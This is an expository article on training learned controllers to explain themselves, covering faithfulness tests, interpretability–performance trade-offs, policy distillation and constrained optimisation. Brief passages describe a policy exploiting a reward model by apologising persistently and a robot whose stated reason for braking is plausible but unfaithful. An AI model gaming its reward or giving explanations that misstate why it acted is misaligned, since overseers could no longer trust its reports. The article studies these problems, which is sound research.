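# Training controllers to be explainable: effects on performance and on the faithfulness of explanations

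## How an explanation can enter a controller's training

A learned controller is a program that chooses actions by a rule it acquired from data or from trial and error, rather than by rules an engineer wrote. Driving models, game-playing agents and many robots work this way. The rule is usually stored in a neural network, a large array of adjustable numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers why a car braked. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply such reasons. Many of its methods explain a finished controller from outside. Others make explanation part of the training, which then adjusts the numbers to improve the controller's explanations as well as its behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether this makes the controller better or worse at its job, and about whether an explanation optimised in training still describes the decision.

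### A robot that brakes and reports why

Take a delivery robot on a pavement. Several times a second it receives a camera image (its observation, or loosely its state) and picks one of three actions: drive, slow down or brake. Its *policy* is the learned rule that leads from the image to the action, usually by giving each action a probability. The designer sets rewards, say +10 for a delivered parcel, a small penalty for every second on the way and −100 for touching a pedestrian. The total over one delivery run, or episode, is the *return*. Reinforcement learning is the trial-and-error procedure that adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

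$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $R(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The robot could also output the text "pedestrian ahead" whenever it brakes. No term in the formula depends on that text, so the robot is not penalized when the report is false.

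Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, divide explanations into intrinsic ones, where the model is simple enough to understand directly, and post-hoc ones, where an additional model explains an existing one. A post-hoc explainer doesn't change the policy, so an engineer can replace it without affecting how a robot drives. An *explanation objective* is any loss or reward that is computed from the policy's explanation and used to train the policy. With such an objective, changing how the robot explains its braking can also change when it brakes.

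### Four routes

**Predicting given explanations.** The mildest method is to train the agent to predict, as a side task, explanations that come from an outside source. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) put simulated agents in rooms with four objects and rewarded them for picking the odd one out. The environment generated sentences stating which feature made a choice right or wrong, and an extra output of the network learned to produce them. Training this output also changed the internal representations that the policy used. The agents needed no explanations at test time.

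Learning to predict explanations as a side task can strongly affect an agent's behaviour. In one experiment, the correct object had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn the reward by using any of the three. Agents that had learned to predict explanations mentioning only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time in a later test where the three no longer coincided. However, these explanations describe the task, and they may not reflect how the agent chose, since the method doesn't require it to use anything like them.

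**Adding a loss on attribution maps.** An attribution map, or saliency map, gives each input feature (here each pixel) a score for how much it influenced the decision. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, compute such a map for the network's value estimate $Q(s,a)$, its forecast of the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. They keep the highest-scoring pixels, blank out the rest, and penalise the network if its forecast changes:

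$$L_Q + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M, a)\big)^2\right]$$

Here $L_Q$ is the ordinary loss for learning values, $M$ is the mask of important pixels, and the trade-off weight $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation objective counts. A further loss trains the network to predict its own map from an altered copy of the image. The penalty only pushes the agent to rely on whatever it already relies on most. Other methods instead specify where the agent should look, by comparing its map with a mask that a person drew.

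**Rewarding written reasons.** When a model writes text before or alongside its action, a judge can score the text and the score can serve as reward. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) do this for a driving model, using a learned critic, in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example outside driving. A language model writes eight candidate explanations for the same input, and a frozen simulator of human decisions gives each a reward $r_k$. Training then favours the candidates whose reward is above the group's mean, by the amount $(r_k - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$.

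**The designer can restrict the policy to a readable form**, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. This requires no score for explanations. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, lists 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable *surrogate*, a second model that imitates an opaque policy. A surrogate restricts the controller only if the engineer uses it in place of the opaque policy. Decision trees are awkward to train because their yes-or-no branches provide no gradient. One method that Milani and colleagues describe trains a tree with graded branches and then converts these to yes-or-no branches, which lowers performance.

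Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs checking like any other. They give the example of attention, the weights a language network uses to combine its inputs. Researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on that view.

### Four words for a good explanation

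*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the decision, and *plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Both definitions follow Jacovi and Goldberg, who treat faithfulness as a matter of degree because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. *Fidelity* is a narrower measure, the share of cases in which a surrogate makes the same decision as the policy it copies, though many papers, including one by Cheng and colleagues, use "fidelity" and "faithfulness" interchangeably. *Consistency* is agreement between what the explanation states and what the policy does.

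An explanation can be plausible, consistent with the robot's behaviour and matched by a surrogate with perfect fidelity, yet still be false. Suppose that in the district where the robot trained, every painted crossing it met had somebody on it, and nobody crossed anywhere else. The robot has learned to brake for the stripes. Its text output, trained on human-written reasons, reads "braking, pedestrian ahead". This report is plausible, and it is consistent because the robot does brake. A one-rule surrogate, "if pedestrian, brake", matches the robot on every frame of the driving log, so its fidelity is perfect. But the explanation is false, because the robot is responding to the stripes and would not brake for a person crossing elsewhere.

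Foutter and colleagues note that written reasons in general must be consistent to be faithful, but consistency is not sufficient, because the policy may compute its action without using the text.

Conversely, a faithful explanation can look absurd. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, trained image classifiers (not controllers) on pictures of clothing with a coloured square in the corner that tended to match the label. The classifiers used the square, so a map that highlights it is faithful.

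So researchers can't measure faithfulness by asking people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people could tell how the model decided, they would not need the explanation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes that researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with human ones or by collecting people's opinions. An explanation objective built from human ratings or hand-drawn masks is therefore a plausibility objective.

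An explanation's usefulness also doesn't prove that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlights would help users do better at their task but would not show how the system reached its answers.

### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that conclusions vary with the proxy. The most common tests are intervention tests, which change the input or the explanation and check whether the decision changes accordingly. For example, suppose a robot brakes and gives the reason "pedestrian ahead". If that was the real reason, the robot should drive on when a tester erases the pedestrian from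 its camera image. A tester can also overwrite the robot's written reason with "path clear" and check whether it still brakes.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes three standard measures of faithfulness based on perturbing the input. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score for its chosen output on input $x$, and let $R$ be the set of features the explanation marks as important.

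- *Comprehensiveness* is $s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$, the drop in score after deleting the marked features. Higher is better.
- *Sufficiency* is $s(x) - s(x^{R})$, the drop after deleting everything else. Lower is better.
- *Infidelity* applies to attribution scores $\phi$. It is $\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x-I)])^2\big]$, the average squared error when the scores predict how far a random disturbance $I$ will move the output. Lower is better.

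Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Suppose a robot's braking score is 0.95 with a pedestrian, stripes and a red signal in view. The pedestrian alone gives 0.60, and adding the signal doesn't change that. The stripes alone give 0.10, but the stripes and signal together give 0.85. One explanation names the pedestrian and another names the stripes. The pedestrian ranks higher on sufficiency, because keeping only the pedestrian lowers the score by 0.35, while keeping only the stripes lowers it by 0.85. The stripes rank higher on comprehensiveness, because deleting them lowers the score by 0.35, while deleting the pedestrian lowers it by only 0.10. Both rankings are valid, because "because of the pedestrian" can mean that the pedestrian was enough or that the robot would not have braked otherwise. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the explanation's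 intended use must determine which meaning applies.

For controllers, Cheng and colleagues report a version of the deletion test that runs over whole episodes. Researchers remove the features or time steps that the explanation marks as critical and measure how far the agent's performance falls. As a cross-check, they remove the uncritical ones, which should make little difference. This is practical, but it tests importance for the return, which is not quite the same as importance for the decision. If two ways round a litter bin are equally quick, removing whatever made the robot go left will not lower its return. Deletion also creates images the policy has never met, such as a street with a grey patch where a person stood, and the policy may react more to the patch than to the person's absence.

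Written explanations need to be tested with more realistic edits to the input. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a second language model to make such edits to a question, then compares what changed the answer with what the explanation cited. On one medical question, two models' explanations often omitted the patient's mental status on arrival, although it had a relatively large effect on the answer. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) instead checks whether an explanation lets an evaluator predict the model's behaviour in unseen states. However, an explanation that states a few simple behaviours may face easier tests than one that describes a broad policy.

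### The feedback loop

In ordinary classifier training the pictures stay the same however the classifier changes. A controller helps to choose its own data, and with an explanation objective this produces a loop:

1. The policy acts, and each action comes with an explanation, such as a map or a sentence.
2. A judge scores the explanation. The judge may be a formula that compares maps with masks, or a trained critic.
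3. The score moves the policy's parameters. Where explanation and action share parameters, the driving shifts too.
4. The changed policy meets new states. A robot that now prefers side streets sees parked vans and bins where it used to see crossings, and the sentences it writes change as well.

The cycle then repeats, but such material may be new to the explainer or judge. Cheng and colleagues note that explanation methods built on stored past episodes are weak at measuring the importance of unseen states. Milani and colleagues make a similar point about surrogates, which learn only from situations the original policy visited.

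The judge's side is better documented for language models, where the judge is a reward model that is trained on people's preferences and then used to train the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains the statistical concern that a judge that is accurate on the responses it learned from is not guaranteed to be accurate on those that optimisation leads to. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had come to score apologies highly, the policy apologised persistently, and the training run collapsed. One remedy is to retrain the judge as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that doing this at intervals during training clearly improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks.

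Bertoin and colleagues describe their loop as a "virtuous circle", in which sharper maps train better features and better features yield sharper maps. They say this works only if the first maps are reasonably good. By the same mechanism, an agent that starts out looking at the stripes would learn to focus on them more.

### Two questions that need separate measurements

Adding an explanation objective to training can therefore change both the policy's performance and the faithfulness of its explanations. The policy may collect more or less return than the same policy trained without the objective. Its explanations may also describe its decisions better or worse than before, as measured by a test that was not used in training.

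A score that combines return and explanation quality doesn't show how training affected either performance or faithfulness. With a weight of 20 on the explanation score, a robot with a return of 90 and an explanation score of 0.5 totals 100, and so does one with a return of 82 and an explanation score of 0.9. Reporting the two parts separately shows the effect on performance but not on faithfulness, because the explanation score typically measures plausibility or consistency, and the controller was trained to raise that score.

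Dembinsky and colleagues measured accuracy, reliance on the object, plausibility and faithfulness separately, and found that they did not always improve together. Objectives that act on attribution maps raised plausibility, meaning the share of the map that fell on the object, by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy on pictures with the shortcut scrambled by at most 1.6 points. Training on pictures with everything but the object masked out improved behaviour more. However, when backgrounds matched labels 95% of the time, this training improved accuracy but lowered the faithfulness score under all six explanation methods. When the coloured square matched labels equally often, a combination of objectives improved accuracy, reliance on the object and plausibility, but faithfulness still fell. The researchers interpret this to mean that training moved the explanation further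 towards the object than it moved the classifier.

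## Whether explainability must cost performance

Many researchers expect an explainable controller to perform worse than an opaque one. *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual reason for linear policies, which choose actions by weighted sums of their inputs. In complex tasks, the right action may depend on the inputs in ways that no weighted sum can express. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for scheduling policies learned as programs. Deeper programs make stronger policies, but people struggle to read large ones, so the researchers limited the depth to four.

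### The argument for a cost

The basic argument needs no experiment. Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies that a designer could train, and $\Pi_E$ the ones that count as explainable. Every policy in $\Pi_E$ is also in $\Pi$, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_E} \eta(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \eta(\pi)$$

where $\eta(\pi)$ is the expected return. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, prove the equivalent for classifiers, with error in place of return. They leave open what "interpretable" means, because the inequality holds for any subset. An explanation objective forbids no policy, but the same reasoning covers it: the policy that maximises return plus a weighted explanation score can't have a higher return than the policy that maximises return alone.

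The inequality allows the performance loss to be zero and doesn't show how large it is, but researchers can compute it for small tasks. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) did this for decision trees of depth 3, which choose an action after at most three yes-or-no tests. They used a solver to search for the tree with the highest expected return in each of 13 problems with fully known rules, including blackjack, a traffic junction and a walk across a frozen lake with holes. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the unrestricted optimum scores 1, the trees came close to 1 in eight problems. In seven problems the solver proved that no better tree of that depth exists, and the lowest score among these was 0.95. The much lower scores, such as 0.68 on the biggest frozen lake, all came from problems where the solver ran out of time after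 two hours, so better trees of that depth may exist there. *SPOT* (2025) presents a faster search that finds optimal or near-optimal trees in problems where the earlier method fails or takes too long.

Accepting a tiny loss can make a policy much easier to read. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a hillside grid that must reach a repair site without hitting obstacles and has a 10% chance of sliding south at every move. A tree that reproduces the optimal controller exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out choices that don't matter, such as those for squares the robot never visits, cuts it to 21 nodes with no loss. If the designer accepts a success probability up to 0.001 below the optimum, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the side, then down. With a permitted loss of 0.01, nearly half of the paper's benchmarks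 needed only one node, which gives the same action in every situation. This also suggests many of the benchmarks are easy.

### Why training can reverse the comparison

Both methods need a complete mathematical model of the task, and nobody has one for a city street, so designers of street robots can only compare the policies that training finds. Suppose the best possible opaque policy for a delivery robot would have a return of 95 and the best possible readable one 92. If training finds an opaque policy with a return of 85 and a readable one with a return of 90, the readable policy performs better, even though the inequality between the best possible policies still holds.

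Dziugaite and colleagues explain when this can happen by splitting a learned classifier's error into two parts. Approximation error is the error of the best classifier in the permitted set, and restricting the set cannot lower it. Estimation error is the learned classifier's additional error, which arises because the learner fits quirks of a limited number of examples. A smaller set often reduces estimation error. A restriction therefore improves accuracy if it lowers estimation error by more than it raises approximation error. With plentiful data, estimation error is already small, so reducing it improves accuracy little.

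A restriction can also make the search harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of short logical formulas made of three lists of conditions joined by "or". Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can reliably learn such a rule if it must write the rule in this form. An efficient algorithm can learn the same rule if it is allowed to write a much longer formula, which is harder to read.

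Restricting a policy may also help by excluding accidental cues. The robot described earlier brakes for painted stripes because people crossed only there in its training district. A policy that brakes for people would earn the same return in that district, and more data from the same streets wouldn't distinguish the two. If the designer permits only rules about detected people and vehicles, training can't produce the stripes policy. This restriction doesn't lower the return in the district, and it helps in places where people cross away from the stripes. It works only if the designer chose the right features, since a vocabulary that included stripes but not people would exclude the policy that brakes for people. Explanations learned as a side task can similarly influence which cues an agent uses.

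Experiments have found both losses and gains in performance. Ringer and Tokic's *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) fitted decision trees with up to 1,024 leaves to copy trained networks on ten simulated tasks. On most tasks the tree performed about as well as the network. On two tasks in which a simulated body learns to run or walk, return fell from 8,898 to 5,023 (HalfCheetah) and from 3,917 to 1,815 (Walker2d). On LunarLander, in which a spacecraft must land, the tree scored 233 and the network 149. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the network may have overfitted. However, the network scored well below LunarLander's usual pass mark of 200, so the tree's higher score is weak evidence that readable policies perform better.

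A tree with 1,024 leaves is hardly readable, so Ringer and Tokic then removed branches gradually. Return usually stayed about the same until the tree reached a certain size, then dropped sharply. Sometimes, though, a smaller tree did better than a larger one. On a version of LunarLander with continuous controls, average return fell from 237 with 1,024 leaves to 138 with 116, but was 206 with 32. Scores varied a lot around these averages.

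### Many equally good policies

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the *Rashomon effect*, after a film whose witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Many different models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different variables. For a controller, the relevant set is

$$\{\pi : \eta(\pi) \ge \eta^* - \varepsilon\}$$

where $\eta^*$ is the best possible return and $\varepsilon$ is a loss the designer will accept. If this set contains an explainable policy, explainability need cost no more than $\varepsilon$. The five-node tree for the hillside robot is one such policy. Nothing guarantees that every task has one, but the more varied the good policies are, the better the odds.

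Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, looked for a strict form of the Rashomon effect, in which policies behave identically and differ only internally. In their task, a simulated taxi must deliver passengers before its fuel runs out. They used a model checker, a program that works out every possible course of events, to compute an optimal policy for completing five jobs. They then trained 100 neural networks to imitate that policy's action in every state, each starting from different random numbers.

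Gross and colleagues built a complete map of each policy's possible behaviour, because passengers appear at random and test drives could miss a difference that shows up only in rare situations. From the starting state, their tool looked up the policy's action, added every possible next state and its probability, and repeated this for each new state. Policies with the same map behave identically in that task. Of the 100 policies, 82 shared one map and were certain to complete all five jobs.

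The researchers compared the insides of these 82 policies by measuring how sensitive each network's output was to each of ten inputs, such as fuel and position, and ranking the inputs. The rankings differed, but in the 21 policies whose rankings they list, the top five inputs are always the same, and only fuel and the two position coordinates change order among them. A "done" flag always ranks first, although it presumably changes only when the episode ends, so these scores may be a poor guide to what the networks use while driving.

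The policies did diverge when the taxi had to complete more jobs than in training. For five of them, Gross and colleagues computed the probability of completing every job:

| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.23 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.176 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
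| Majority vote | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A designer who picks the most explainable of several identically behaving policies therefore loses no performance under the conditions checked, but the choice can matter a great deal under other conditions. The experiment doesn't show that the most explainable policy is safer, because the researchers didn't test whether the rankings predict which taxi fails first.

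### Distilling networks into programs

Researchers call the training of a surrogate *distillation*. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used it to test whether policies have to give up reward to be interpretable. Their 16 tasks were eight classic control problems (such as balancing a pole), four simulated robots, and four Atari games in which the policies received data about objects on the screen instead of raw pixels. They fitted about 40,000 students, using existing networks as teachers. The students were linear policies, decision trees, "oblique" trees that test weighted sums of inputs, and small neural networks. In the variants that worked best, the student acted and the teacher supplied the right action for each state the student reached, so the student learned from situations its own behaviour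 led to.

To compare such different models, Kohler and colleagues rewrote each one as a plain Python program with every operation spelled out. They used the program's size in bytes to estimate the effort of reading the whole policy, and the time it took to compute one action to estimate the effort of working out a single decision by hand. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by computing time, but a network could be more interpretable than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size. The researchers argue that their measures match the conclusions of earlier user studies, but they did not ask anyone to read these programs.

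The trade-off varied by task. On LunarLander, programs could be simplified up to a point without losing reward. On Pong, only students that were simple enough reached the pass mark. On Seaquest, whose state takes 180 numbers to describe, no student reached it. The number of inputs was the best predictor of how interpretable a task's good policies were. No type of model was best on every task. A small neural network offered the best compromise on LunarLander, and a tree did on Pong.

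Kohler and colleagues conclude that increasing interpretability does not necessarily reduce performance and can even raise it. The Pong result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because they set the pass mark no higher than the teacher's own score. The complex teacher therefore passed too, and the simple students outperformed only other students. Pass marks can also hide a loss in performance. Some fairly interpretable policies passed the mark of 3,000 on HalfCheetah, but the network that Ringer and Tokic used on that task scored almost three times that.

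Some of the loss in such experiments comes from copying a teacher, and training a readable policy directly might avoid it. Vos and Verwer compared their optimised trees with trees of the same depth that VIPER, a standard distillation method, had fitted to an optimal teacher. On the biggest frozen lake, the optimised tree scored 0.68 and the copied tree 0.19. The teacher often walked through the right-hand part of the lake, so VIPER used some of the tree's few branches to imitate its moves there. The copied tree never got that far, and it had too few other branches to avoid the holes on the left.

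### Copying a policy's mistakes

In the frozen lake experiment the teacher was optimal. When the teacher makes mistakes, copying it has a further drawback, which Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, called the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. Suppose a researcher extracts readable rules from a neural network. The rules' fidelity is the share of test cases in which they agree with the network, and their accuracy is the share in which they are right. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules can't both match it and be right. Rules with 100% fidelity therefore have exactly the network's accuracy, and in general the two accuracies differ by at most the share of cases where the rules and the network disagree. If the network is right 90% of the time and fidelity is 98%, the rules are right between 88% and 92% of the time.

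Zhou argues that researchers must decide what the rules are for. Rules that will replace the network should be judged only by their accuracy, while rules meant to help people understand the network should be judged by their fidelity to it. For the second purpose, rules that are more accurate than the network are undesirable because they hide its mistakes. A robot that followed the rule "if pedestrian, brake" would drive better than the robot that responds to stripes, but an engineer who relied on that rule to understand the robot that responds to stripes would miss its fault.

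*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) applies this to controllers, where the problem gets worse. A controller has no list of correct actions to match, so return takes the place of accuracy. Fidelity also becomes ambiguous. A researcher can measure it on the states that the original policy visits, on those that the surrogate visits, or on a selection of important states, and the results will generally differ. Even 98% fidelity no longer guarantees that the two policies perform similarly, because a single disagreement may take the surrogate to a state that the original never visits, and further differences can build up from there.

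In Bewley's driving experiments, the largest decision trees predicted the original policies' actions with more than 99.9% accuracy on test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. In another team's Mario game experiment, trees trained to copy a policy levelled off at about 30% less reward than the original, and doubling the tree's size did not help. Like Zhou, Bewley advises researchers to commit to one goal, optimising return if they want to build a readable controller or fidelity if they want to study an opaque one.

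Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, combined the two goals in a method called FIPE. It evaluates a readable student by the reward

$$U_t(s) - \lambda\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\big)^2$$

where $U_t(s)$ is the discounted return from time $t$ on, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the teacher gives to action $a$ in state $s$, $\tilde\pi(a \mid s)$ is the student's probability for that action, and $\lambda$ is the trade-off weight. Suppose the teacher chooses a bad action with probability 0.9 and the student has learned to choose it with probability only 0.1. The squared difference is 0.64, so with $\lambda = 20$ the student pays a penalty of 12.8. If avoiding the mistake adds less than that to the return, the formula favours repeating it.

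Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty does not reduce return in the long run, because it shrinks to zero as the student approaches the teacher. But a student that matches the teacher everywhere also repeats the teacher's mistakes, so it gets the same return. A readable student may also be too simple to match the teacher that closely.

Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the video game StarCraft II. With three marines on each side, FIPE's decision trees agreed with the teacher on 89% of decisions and won 88% of battles, while VIPER's agreed on 66% and won 78%. Fidelity and performance rose together, as one would expect when a student plays worse than its teacher and can still improve by copying it. With eight marines on each side, the student with higher fidelity won fewer battles. FIPE's trees agreed with the teacher on 79% of decisions but won only 24% of battles. When the researchers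 replaced the tree with a support vector machine, a more flexible model that is harder to read, the student agreed on 77% of decisions and won 79% of battles. They acknowledge that their students win less often than the teacher and can't fully replace it.

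## Weights and constraints that protect performance

Anyone who trains a controller with an explanation objective must decide how much return to give up for better explanations. Suppose an engineer can give a delivery robot any of four policies. $J$ is a policy's expected return (written $\eta(\pi)$ earlier), and $E$ is the average score, between 0 and 1, that a judge gives the policy's reports.

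| Policy | Return $J$ | Explanation score $E$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.20 |
| B | 97 | 0.60 |
| C | 80 | 0.95 |
| D | 90 | 0.70 |

### Weights and floors

The simplest method is to add the two scores and train the robot to maximise

$$J(\pi) + w\,E(\pi)$$

where $w$ is the trade-off weight. Below $w = 7.5$, policy A has the highest total. At 7.5 it ties with B, whose extra 0.40 of explanation score is then worth exactly the 3 points of return it costs. B stays ahead until $w$ reaches about 48.6, and above that C wins. Raising the weight from 48 to 49 therefore cuts the return from 97 to 80. No weight leads to D, which beats B only when $w$ is above 70 and beats C only when $w$ is below 40.

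These thresholds depend on the units of reward. If the engineer multiplies every task reward by 10, the streets and the best routes stay the same, but the thresholds rise to 75 and about 486, so a weight of 20, which used to produce B, now produces A. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue that tuning such weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself, because a weight has no straightforward relation to the resulting return. Designers still often fix the weight in advance, as they did for driving models trained with a critic called Pinocchio and for controllers that divide a mobile network's capacity among services.

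The alternative is to set a minimum return, or floor, and get the best explanations that it allows:

$$\max_{\pi} E(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge J_{\min}$$

With a floor of 90, C drops out and D has the highest explanation score of the remaining policies. If the rewards grow tenfold, the engineer changes the floor to 900 and gets D again. The reverse form sets a minimum for the explanations:

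$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E(\pi) \ge E_{\min}$$

A minimum explanation score of 0.5 gives B, and one of 0.65 gives D.

A floor is easier to state than a weight, but return above the floor counts for nothing. With a floor of 90, the engineer gives up 7 points of return to move from B to D and gains only 0.10 in explanation score. At a weight of 20, that gain would be worth 2 points of return.

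In theory, the engineer can beat D by keeping two controllers and drawing one at random for each delivery. If B drives 10 deliveries out of 17 and C drives the other 7, the average return is exactly 90 and the average explanation score is about 0.74, compared with D's 0.70. D's weighted total is therefore always lower than the mixture's, which is an average of B's and C's totals. This means that B or C always has a higher total than D, so no weight leads to D. D may still be the better choice in practice, because with the mixture 41% of customers get a robot whose expected return is 80.

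### A weight that adjusts itself

Few engineers can list their candidate policies in a table, so they need a training procedure that respects a floor. The standard one uses the *Lagrangian*, which for a floor of 90 is

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = E(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J(\pi) - 90\big)$$

The number $\lambda \ge 0$, the Lagrange multiplier, is a price on missing the floor. For any fixed positive $\lambda$, maximising this expression is the same as maximising $J + wE$ with $w = 1/\lambda$. The difference is that the procedure, which engineers call dual ascent or dual descent depending on the sign convention, changes the weight during training:

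1. Start with $\lambda = 0$.
2. Train a policy to maximise $E + \lambda J$.
3. Measure the policy's return.
4. Replace $\lambda$ by $\max\big(0,\ \lambda - \beta\,(J - 90)\big)$, where $\beta$ is a small step size. The multiplier rises if the return is below 90 and falls if it is above.
5. Go back to step 2.

With $\beta = 0.001$, the four policies give these first rounds:

| Round | $\lambda$ | Best policy | Its return | Next $\lambda$ |
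|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | C | 80 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.010 | C | 80 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | C | 80 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.030 | B | 97 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.023 | B | 97 | 0.016 |
| 6 | 0.016 | C | 80 | 0.026 |

The multiplier never settles. From round 4 on, the procedure repeats a 17-round cycle, with B in 10 rounds and C in 7, the same proportions as in the best mixture. The average return over a cycle is 90, but no single round produces a policy with that return. Stopping training at an arbitrary round gives either B or C, and C's return is 10 points below the floor.

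*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that fixed reward weights can fail even in a very simple task. An agent moves between a central area and two regions that it must monitor. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible in the centre. An agent that chooses between its two permitted moves by coin flip solves the task. But if the designer gives each place a fixed reward per visit, the agent earns the most by spending all its time in one region or by avoiding both regions as far as it can, unless the rewards are exactly equal. If they are equal, every policy earns the same, so the rewards don't favour the correct one. Under the multiplier procedure, the agent switched back and forth between policies that each broke the requirements, though its behaviour averaged over time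 satisfied them.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose continuing to update the multipliers after training. The policy receives the current multipliers as an extra input, and when the agent has neglected a region, that region's multiplier rises, which makes the agent go there. In a larger version with four regions, the agent spent the required share of time in each region in all 100 test runs. This works well for monitoring, but a delivery robot would alternate between careful driving and well-explained driving, depending on how its recent deliveries went. An engineer could instead average all the policies from training, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this may require storing them all.

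Training a policy to completion in every round takes too long, so engineers usually alternate small updates of the policy with even smaller updates of the multiplier. This adds a delay. In the monitoring task, the multiplier kept growing while the policy relearned its behaviour, so temporary violations were larger.

Learned multipliers are an alternative to fixed weights in related problems. In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) train policies to withstand small disturbances to their input. They note that the usual robustness penalty with a fixed weight is the Lagrangian method with its multiplier frozen, and they instead update the multiplier along with the policy. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) applies the Lagrangian to interpretability in the reverse form, adding a penalty to the task loss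 for each way a model departs from an interpretable structure. The paper cautions that this encourages interpretability locally but doesn't guarantee it, and uses a different approach when the constraints must hold.

### The zero-duality-gap theorem

The multiplier procedure makes sense only if some value of $\lambda$ leads to the right answer. Let $P^*$ be the best explanation score of any policy that meets the floor, and define

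$$d(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} L(\pi, \lambda), \qquad D^* = \min_{\lambda \ge 0} d(\lambda)$$

$D^*$ is never below $P^*$, because a policy that meets the floor has a Lagrangian at least as large as its explanation score. The difference $D^* - P^*$ is the *duality gap*. For the four policies, the minimum is at $\lambda \approx 0.0206$, where B and C tie and $D^* \approx 0.744$. If the engineer must choose one policy, $P^*$ is 0.70, the explanation score of policy D, and the gap is about 0.044. If mixtures of policies are allowed, $P^*$ is also about 0.744 and the gap is zero.

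Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is zero for reinforcement learning in general, under these conditions:

- Each score is a discounted sum of rewards $r(s,a)$ that depend only on the state and the action.
- The rewards stay within fixed limits.
- Some policy does strictly better than every floor (*Slater's condition*). Policy A does so here, with a return of 100.
- The designer may choose any policy, including ones that pick actions at random.

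The result isn't obvious, because return is a complicated function of the policy. If a robot brakes a little more often, it reaches different streets, and everything afterwards changes. The proof avoids this difficulty by describing a policy by its *occupation measure* $\rho(s,a)$, the discounted share of time that it spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. In these terms every score is a simple weighted sum:

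$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \rho(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

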